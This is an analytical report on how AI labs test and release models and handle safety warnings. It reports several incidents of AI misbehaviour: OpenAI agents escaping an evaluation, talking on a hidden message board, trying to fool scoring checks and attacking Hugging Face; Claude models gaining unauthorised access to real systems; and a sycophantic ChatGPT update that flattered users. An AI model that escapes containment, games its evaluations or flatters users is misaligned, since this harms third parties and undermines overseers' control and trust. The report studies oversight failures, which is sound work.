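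METR got better terms from Anthropic that October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees. No other evaluator had this much freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

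Labs have a reason to be guarded about access, since an evaluator could carry trade secrets to a rival. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that outside testing may lack "teeth" even when evaluators have full access, because a lab can let them run every test they like and still launch the model.

There is also no settled way to fund independent evaluation, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for it. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The money could relieve the shortage of evaluators, but Accenture would also have a large investment that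 depends partly on labs continuing to want its services.

### Late and missing system cards

In 2025 several labs released models before publishing a safety report, or published no report at all. OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, on 2 February and published its system card on 25 February. It released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, and told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model and did not need a card.

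Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said it had considered the first version experimental, but anyone could already use that version, and the company had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models. Outside experts complained that the card contained little about tests for dangerous abilities.

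Elon Musk's company xAI took longer to publish a model card. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and the card is dated 20 August, 42 days later. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing the model without documentation. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities.

Hendrycks could well be right, because a lab can run its tests on time and publish the results late. A late card is therefore better evidence about a lab's openness than about its testing. It also shows that the lab didn't treat publication as a condition of launch, and the delay left outsiders unable to check the tests during the weeks when a public objection might have had the most effect. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, so a late card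 now carries a legal risk as well as some embarrassment.

### Meta's automated risk review

NPR reported in May 2025, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of its products' risks to privacy and society. Previously, human reviewers generally had to approve a feature before it reached users. Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision. The decision lists the risks an AI system has identified and what the team must do about them before launch.

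Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it would audit the automated decisions. This is a reasonable way to use scarce reviewers if Meta can correctly identify which decisions are low-risk, since many app updates are trivial. But the documents NPR saw showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

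Before the change, a team needed a reviewer's agreement. Now it can go ahead unless its own answers indicate a risk, and the people giving those answers want to launch. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly judge them on privacy. The plan mostly concerned app features, so it is weak evidence of how Meta tests its most capable models for dangerous abilities.

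### Releases and training that labs held back

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI launched Astra with its strongest cybersecurity functions restricted. A limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A partial release like this lets a lab launch a model while withholding the ability that worries its reviewers. It is less useful when the problem is how the model behaves in general, because every customer would get that behaviour.

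OpenAI had this kind of problem with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September it said it was holding the model back because of concerns its researchers had voiced (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. The company was also dissatisfied with how the model reported its actions to users.

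In this case, a warning from researchers did reach the decision-makers, who delayed the launch because of it. The decision is more impressive because customers would probably have paid for the model's extra persistence. But the Wall Street Journal reported the delay before OpenAI announced it. Labs may have postponed other models without outsiders noticing, so a count of known delays probably understates how often labs delay releases.

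OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. OpenAI had a commercial reason not to wait longer, but seven weeks may also have been enough to correct the fault. The two versions' scores on the same test of staying within instructions would help show whether it was corrected.

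Labs also paused some training. In August OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Anthropic said in a post on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. On 20 September OpenAI discovered that a research model had gained limited internet access, and halted training of its most capable models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", Beaumont reported. It restarted on 1 October, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

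OpenAI used those 11 days to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the flaws they found and cut the models off from the live internet (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). But OpenAI decided for itself when it was confident enough to resume training, and it disclosed the restart only on 23 October, 22 days afterwards.

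Anthropic announced its own delays on 30 November. Its chief executive wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the software that detects attempts to use a model for harm. It had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic may also extend its six-week delay to pretraining, which moved the start from November to January. The company had still released updates to its Mythos and Fable models in recent months, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

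Outsiders have only Anthropic's word that pretraining would otherwise have begun in November. The company's staffing decision is a more convincing sign of restraint. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees are to move to work such as alignment from teams that make models more capable or run them. That leaves those teams with fewer people even if the January date was always realistic. Anthropic also accepted these delays less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when investors were watching closely.

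A lab can also gain from announcing a delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, competition for staff rewards visible caution, but it would do less to encourage caution that outsiders can't see, such as an extra month of tests on a model with no announced launch date.

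Anthropic presented its new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. One is a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to help build later ones. The law Amodei proposes would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models. Anthropic may have chosen a much shorter wait for itself because it risks losing ground to rivals.

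Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported on 24 November that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a general halt, and that OpenAI had started offering another new model in ChatGPT the day before.

### Harm before release

Testing times are measured up to the day customers get a model, but the Hugging Face incident happened earlier, during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued afterwards that external deployment was no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal tests. A longer test in an insecure environment adds to the danger, because the model spends more time there.

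In Astra's system card, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff start using it. Evaluators who arrive a few weeks before launch come too late to influence the decision on internal use.

Withholding a release doesn't remove the danger inside the lab. Mills reported that people at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A lab that kept its models internal would have no launch deadline for testing, and under the older rules it might have no system card to publish. Amodei's proposed law would require companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. If they also had to publish the dates, outsiders could check whether the tests came before the model could do harm.

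## What incident investigations found about internal decisions

The dates on a system card show when a lab tested a model, but not who had doubts about it or who overruled them. Enough information is public to trace individual decisions in three cases: a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and four tests in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems.

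Normalisation of deviance, structural secrecy or production pressure could each have played a part in these cases, but so could ordinary mistakes, which even well-run companies make. A mistake is the simplest explanation, so the others need extra evidence, such as a warning and a manager's reply to it.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version turned out to be sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

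OpenAI explained the decision a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when staff tested them separately. One used customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, the model generally did well in automated tests of its abilities and behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model in sessions that OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some said it felt slightly off. A small number of customers then tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, and they seemed to like it.

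OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and researchers were studying people's emotional reliance on chatbots. Test results for the update were good, but a few people were uneasy about it. OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

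The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees about this period. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns, but the company overruled the team because the A/B test showed that users kept coming back. In its own account, OpenAI mentions only that users responded well. The difference matters because return visits are valuable to the business. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a company under enormous pressure to justify its valuation.

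Structural secrecy explains little here, because the testers' doubts reached the people who decided. The company's leaders also had some warning from outside. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that in March, Sam Altman and others received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Normalisation of deviance doesn't fit well either, since OpenAI had set no limit on sycophancy to stretch gradually. No one has reported that the company faced a deadline.

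The case fits better with the burden of proof shifting to those who urge delay. The testers had a concern but no figures to support it, much like Roger Boisjoly the night before the Challenger launch. The company treated the favourable numbers as stronger evidence.

But launching the update despite testers' unease may still have been a reasonable decision for OpenAI at the time. Suppose that 5 updates in 100 have a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. They would feel uneasy about 23 updates, of which only 4, or about 17%, would be faulty. A manager who launched despite their unease would usually be releasing a sound update. Waiting could still be the better choice, because another week of testing does little harm compared with giving hundreds of millions of people a faulty update. OpenAI's account doesn't include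 the real figures, so outsiders can't tell how reliable a warning the testers' unease was.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if nobody could measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned an optional early trial for some releases, and said it would announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The software developer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

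The new rule addresses that mistake but doesn't specify how much unease is enough, so managers can still dismiss a tester's doubts as too vague. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of its researchers' concerns about the model's behaviour.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can attack software. Its agents escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) shows that its own staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks.

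| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report records no wider response |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced a security alert to agents in an ExploitGym run | The staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software server | Staff took the server offline and closed the route they had found |
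| 7 July | No new warning recorded | OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to connect their agents with the attack | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face |

The agents reached the internet again on 8 July and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The attack began two weeks after the on-call staff let the evaluation continue. OpenAI realised what its agents had done about eight weeks after the first observation in May.

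According to a New York Times story that DT Next carried in late September, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the attack to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

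OpenAI's technical report supports the substance of the warning, because the company had previously monitored evaluations less closely than employees' coding work. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

The employees spoke anonymously and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, but Times reporters saw the messages. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the paper that the company took safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for them. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security. The story includes no denial of the exchange.

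### Why OpenAI let the evaluation continue

In their reply, the executives gave the schedule as their reason for pressing on, which is unusually direct evidence of production pressure at an AI lab. But it doesn't show that a deadline kept the June evaluation running. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so that model had no launch date to meet. It did run in the same kind of environment as models with launch dates, so monitoring that OpenAI had left weak to meet those dates could have let the research model escape too.

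Structural secrecy best explains the weeks before the attack, when several groups knew part of the story but their knowledge did not reach the people who had to judge the whole of it. A team saw the message board in May, and on-call staff identified it again on 27 June. Yet when OpenAI was repairing its server on 5 and 6 July, the board's existence was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

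OpenAI's remedies suggest the same diagnosis. It is writing down which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause or restart the work. But a company has a reason to prefer an account in which its leaders did not know. Structural secrecy also can't explain the decision about monitoring, because employees had raised that concern directly with the company's leaders.

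The decision on 27 June looks a little like normalisation of deviance, since staff noticed something that was not supposed to happen, investigated it and let it continue. But a week later OpenAI treated the damage as serious, taking the server offline and reporting the flaw to the software's maker. There is no sign that anyone had recorded the agents' secret communication as acceptable and then judged later cases against it.

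Familiarity with reward hacking may also have affected how the responders saw the message board. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in a way its developers did not intend, as a long-standing problem in all current frontier models. Engineers who see it every day could easily take a message board for another case of it. OpenAI has not published the responders' reasoning, so this is a guess.

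An ordinary error could explain the June decision about equally well. An evaluation of hacking ability will set off security alerts, and someone on call had to decide whether this alert was different. Also, 27 June was a Saturday, so there may have been fewer colleagues to ask.

The restart on 7 July is harder to blame on one person's bad judgement. By then the company knew that agents had taken over a server. It closed the known route and resumed two days after taking the server offline. The leaders responsible did not yet understand that the agents had been working together. If they had, they might have asked what the agents would try next.

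The Times describes a wider pattern of OpenAI giving security a low priority. When researchers from the security firm Hacktron showed in July that they could get into OpenAI's systems, the company's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. This suggests that OpenAI reacted badly to unwelcome warnings, but complaints from outside researchers are weak evidence of how the company handles its own tests.

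Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed cases in which their models got out of a test environment and attacked other systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, blamed very bad security and careless training at OpenAI, but added that its rivals were not much better. If labs with different managers made similar mistakes in the same year, part of the cause was probably shared, such as agents becoming capable faster than anyone had expected.

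### The safeguards that failed in September

OpenAI's August report set out plans to cut high-risk work off from the internet using several independent controls. Less than four weeks later, in September, a model got through the company's new safeguards and reached the internet. A review then found other cases of unauthorised access that nobody had noticed at the time.

OpenAI was still installing some of its new controls, so the failure doesn't prove that it had ignored the lessons of July. Its response had clearly changed since June, when on-call staff let an evaluation continue after learning what the agents were doing. In September OpenAI paused training. The earlier cases are more troubling because they show that agents could still get past OpenAI's monitoring. But the company found them only because it went back and looked, and a lab that searched less carefully would have reported fewer.

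### How Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed

Anthropic started checking its own records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. On 30 July it reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. According to the test instructions, Claude had no internet access, but somebody had left the connection open by mistake.

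Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it relied largely on its partner's settings to keep its models contained. It had no proper process to verify that the environment was closed. The two organisations therefore ran tests whose instructions contradicted the network settings, and each could have assumed the other had made sure the model was offline.

The mistake lasted for months. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found a fourth case, which dated from January. Its first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the set containing this case. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, according to its later assessment of the four incidents. The model actively worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each attack run.

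Production pressure is a poor explanation for the missing checks, because Anthropic had been spending heavily on security. Starting in April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. But Anthropic overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those that outside partners ran. It watched some high-risk evaluations live and usually reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

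Structural secrecy fits this case only loosely. At NASA, warnings weakened as they moved up the hierarchy, whereas at Anthropic nobody had read the transcripts that contained the evidence. Lynn Eden's idea of an organisational frame may fit better, since a lab that thinks of tests as a way to discover danger can easily forget that a test might also cause it. Leaving a connection open is an ordinary error, but relying on a single safeguard is harder to excuse because Anthropic had deliberately removed the models' usual protections for these tests.

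There is better evidence of time pressure in training. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped changing the tasks for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept faulty tasks in training longer. Anthropic suspects that such faults contributed to the incidents. The reviewers may have grown used to the warnings, or may just have had too many to read.

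### What Anthropic's pre-release audit missed

Anthropic wrote in the later assessment that the audits it ran before releasing its models "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real. The auditors had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within the rules.

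OpenAI's evaluation also contained tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm before a test that each task is solvable and that the environment is closed. It also wants instructions to forbid internet access outright instead of stating that there is none, since that statement may be false.

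Anthropic's system cards come closer to showing normalisation of deviance than anything else in the three cases. They had already described milder forms of the behaviour. Claude Fable 5, for example, found reasons to fix prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. If reviewers compared each new model with the last, they could have become used to models that find reasons for breaking rules. But Anthropic found that this kind of biased reasoning had generally become less common in its newer models, with Mythos 5 as an outlier. A researcher would need to see the reviewers' discussions to know whether their standard had changed.

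Safety standards could drift if reviewers only compare each model with earlier ones. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic isn't sure how far these results apply to real situations. If the next model scores 25%, reviewers could record an improvement without ever having decided what rate is acceptable.

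### How far to trust the labs' own reports

The labs wrote most of these accounts and chose what to investigate, so it's hard to know what they left out. Their admissions, such as the decision on 27 June, are fairly credible, because a company gains little by inventing an embarrassing decision.

Within days, other AI executives were demanding details of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that outside advisers were helping with its review and that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing it, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI's report came out about five weeks after the first disclosure and focuses on technical lessons. It includes the on-call staff's advice but doesn't explain their reasons, and it doesn't mention the employees' emails. A separate review of how OpenAI responds to such incidents is continuing.

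The security firm CrowdStrike helped with the investigation, working for OpenAI's lawyers. That arrangement is common after a security breach, but it gives everyone involved a reason to be careful about admitting fault. The commission that investigated Challenger could question the people who had been on the conference call. Nobody with comparable powers has published an account of the decisions at OpenAI.

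Early reports can also contain honest mistakes. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures and wrote that Claude seemed to believe the targets were part of a simulation. It later withdrew this, saying that it had relied too much on the models' own statements and that wanting to disclose quickly had limited its first analysis.

Hindsight affects all the reports. OpenAI reread millions of records knowing what it was looking for, and the alert of 27 June stands out because of what happened two weeks later. The company doesn't say how many similar alerts its staff had correctly dismissed. A fairer way to judge the decision would be to mix that alert with a few dozen harmless ones, show them all to experienced responders who didn't know the outcome, and ask which evaluations they would stop.

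### What METR and Redwood could investigate

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. OpenAI let them see more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts, as well as over 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

OpenAI describes the agents that attacked Hugging Face as looking for the answers to their tasks, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, because they thought it would detect answers obtained by cheating. METR also found that OpenAI had not switched on the check the agents were trying to fool, so agents could have scored full marks by cheating, which would have made the model look better at the test than it was.

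OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the observation in May. The scope also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack. The evaluators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, and they estimated that their data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that often made mistakes. These analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the evaluators could not rule out that it had lied to them.

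OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms, and it also commented on the emphasis and tone. METR states at the top that nothing important to the conclusions is missing, except where the text notes it. The evaluators admit that they considered whether a harsh report would discourage labs from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their edits, but they stand by their conclusions. This disclosure makes the report more trustworthy, but it also supports Lawrence Chan's point that evaluators have to keep a lab's goodwill.

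A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* objected that the investigation's methods would fail "catastrophically" in a more serious case. Another comment noted that OpenAI had at least let the evaluators come back twice after their first two-day visit proved too short. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to search the training data and, ideally, test how a model behaves without parts of it. That could explain the agents' behaviour, but investigators would need emails, meeting notes and interviews to explain what the managers did.

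### For and against embedded assessments

Outside evaluators working inside a lab might notice a problem before it becomes an incident. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that labs host such evaluators continuously and that the evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months. The evaluators would examine how labs monitor and restrict their internal agents and whether staff respond properly to alerts. Serious concerns would go to the board or another oversight body and, if that failed, to the government.

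A trial at Anthropic in March 2026 offers practical evidence for outside review. One METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, and found several that the company had not known about. METR thought that one of them would have been very hard to spot without knowing how Anthropic's systems worked. Preparing for outside review can also help, as Anthropic came across its January incident while preparing records for METR.

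Labs have reasons besides trade secrets to hesitate before letting evaluators in. Supporting evaluators takes up staff time, and the evaluators' notes might end up in court, as happened when an American judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While the scheme remains voluntary, a lab that lets evaluators in takes on risks that a more secretive rival avoids. Charnock and colleagues think supervised access, confidentiality agreements and waiting periods before evaluators can join a competitor would make the risks manageable.

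They suggest that contracts could let a lab withdraw from an assessment before the evaluators publish, but this would weaken the scheme by allowing the lab to suppress the findings that the public most needs to see. The vehicle inspectors adopted the pass rate of each new workplace, and an evaluator who spends months among a lab's staff may similarly come to share their sense of what is normal. Rotating the evaluators would help, although new ones would need time to learn the lab's systems.

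An embedded evaluator would probably have made little difference to the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI already had the warning and chose to launch. The Hugging Face attack is a better argument for embedding evaluators, because one at OpenAI in June could have questioned the decision to let the evaluation run and raised it with the board's safety committee. The evaluator's assessment would need to cover how employees respond to alerts, but the questions in METR's investigation were about the agents and their test.

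## What safety staff say about their influence

Outside evaluators at OpenAI studied what its agents had done rather than how its managers treat safety staff, so most of what the public knows about that treatment comes from the staff themselves. Some resign and explain why, others talk to journalists anonymously, and a few have answered academics' questions in interviews and surveys. Their accounts are better evidence that managers refused requests than of why they refused, because employees usually know whether their team got what it asked for but often have to guess the manager's reasons.

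### The computing power that OpenAI promised

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date". The team needed a lot of computing power because it planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research and then run that system on a large scale.

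Leike resigned ten months later, within days of Sutskever. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI then broke up the team and gave its roughly 25 members other work.

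In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team confirmed that it was short of compute. OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between. Managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn.

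In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*) that four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its share of OpenAI's compute at 1 to 2%. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

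Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on how it meant to calculate the 20%, and one of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. If it meant the last of these, a team with 1 to 2% in its first year was on schedule. OpenAI had also written that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted those teams' computing power towards the 20%.

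The two percentages may be shares of different totals. OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, while the New Yorker's figure is a share of the company's compute, which was growing. If the total had doubled, 2% of it would equal 4% of the 2023 amount, which is still less than 5% a year.

Leike called the promise "a pretty effective retention tool". According to the New Yorker, when he complained, Murati told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Her answer doesn't fit well with the generous readings. If OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, she could have told him to wait.

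Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the board, including Sutskever, fired Sam Altman and the staff rebelled until he returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough standing to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. Both accounts could be true, but if the shortage did start that early, even Sutskever, who was chief scientist and sat on the board, had been unable to secure the compute the company had publicly promised.

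OpenAI's leaders also had a scientific reason to refuse. In their reply to Leike, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, favoured testing models under development over theoretical work on future ones. A manager who shared that view might have given the chips to someone else even if no product had needed them.

### Coxon and Robinson

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports that he had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, so he helped build the models and was not on a safety team.

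Coxon's account is weaker evidence about Anthropic's conduct than the attention he received might suggest. He had worked there for only four months, and he said in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead. He worried that a lab under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process".

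He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the danger but felt they had to race because someone less careful might win. He also said that executives and senior researchers chose moderate words for the press but admitted their fear in private.

Some of Coxon's colleagues openly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Another Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying," according to a New York Times article in The Irish Times. If that is right, Anthropic's leaders already know what their staff fear, so structural secrecy describes the company's problem poorly. Better reporting lines would do little to help a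 company that believes it can't risk slowing down alone.

David Robinson, who left OpenAI about three weeks after Coxon's posts, knew the routine of safety review much better than Coxon did. According to The Indian Express, he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches in three and a half years. That averages one launch every three and a half months. He wrote in The Atlantic that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking the care he thinks necessary. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his description of a culture that starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

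Robinson was criticising iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. In an NPR interview, transcribed in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, he said that this had worked well for chatbots but was not enough for agents that take actions. He compared this approach with commercial aviation, where a mechanic who has slept badly can tick the wrong box without causing a disaster, because other checks catch the mistake. OpenAI's June 2026 evaluation had no such second check when the on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop.

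He does not accuse anyone of bad faith. He wrote that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", in a passage quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). He also did not tell NPR about any launch that his team had tried and failed to stop. His account is therefore better evidence that deadlines shorten review than that managers overrule reviewers. Someone who oversees the reports released with each launch is well placed to notice haste, but may not have been present when executives chose the launch date.

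Resignations by safety staff do not always concern safety review. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left in February 2026. He wrote of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" but didn't explain why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI the same week over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT (Tech Brew, 2026). Counting these two departures with those of Leike and Robinson would overstate the evidence about safety review.

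### What anonymous staff say

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to Mills. They included people outside the companies, and she does not say how many worked on safety. Employees and researchers told her they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees thought that executives no longer appreciated how severe the risks were.

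The fear about profits is a prediction. The models that worried these staff were still unreleased, as one would expect if their concerns carried some weight. Some of the staff believed that researchers could solve the control problem, while others thought that companies should stop training new models entirely. A researcher who wants training to stop will feel ignored by a lab that delays a launch for two months, but a colleague who asked for the delay may feel the system worked.

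The New York Times spoke to a dozen employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta for its September article. Six said AI workers were urging top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards. Altman told employees at a meeting that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing four days after Coxon's posts.

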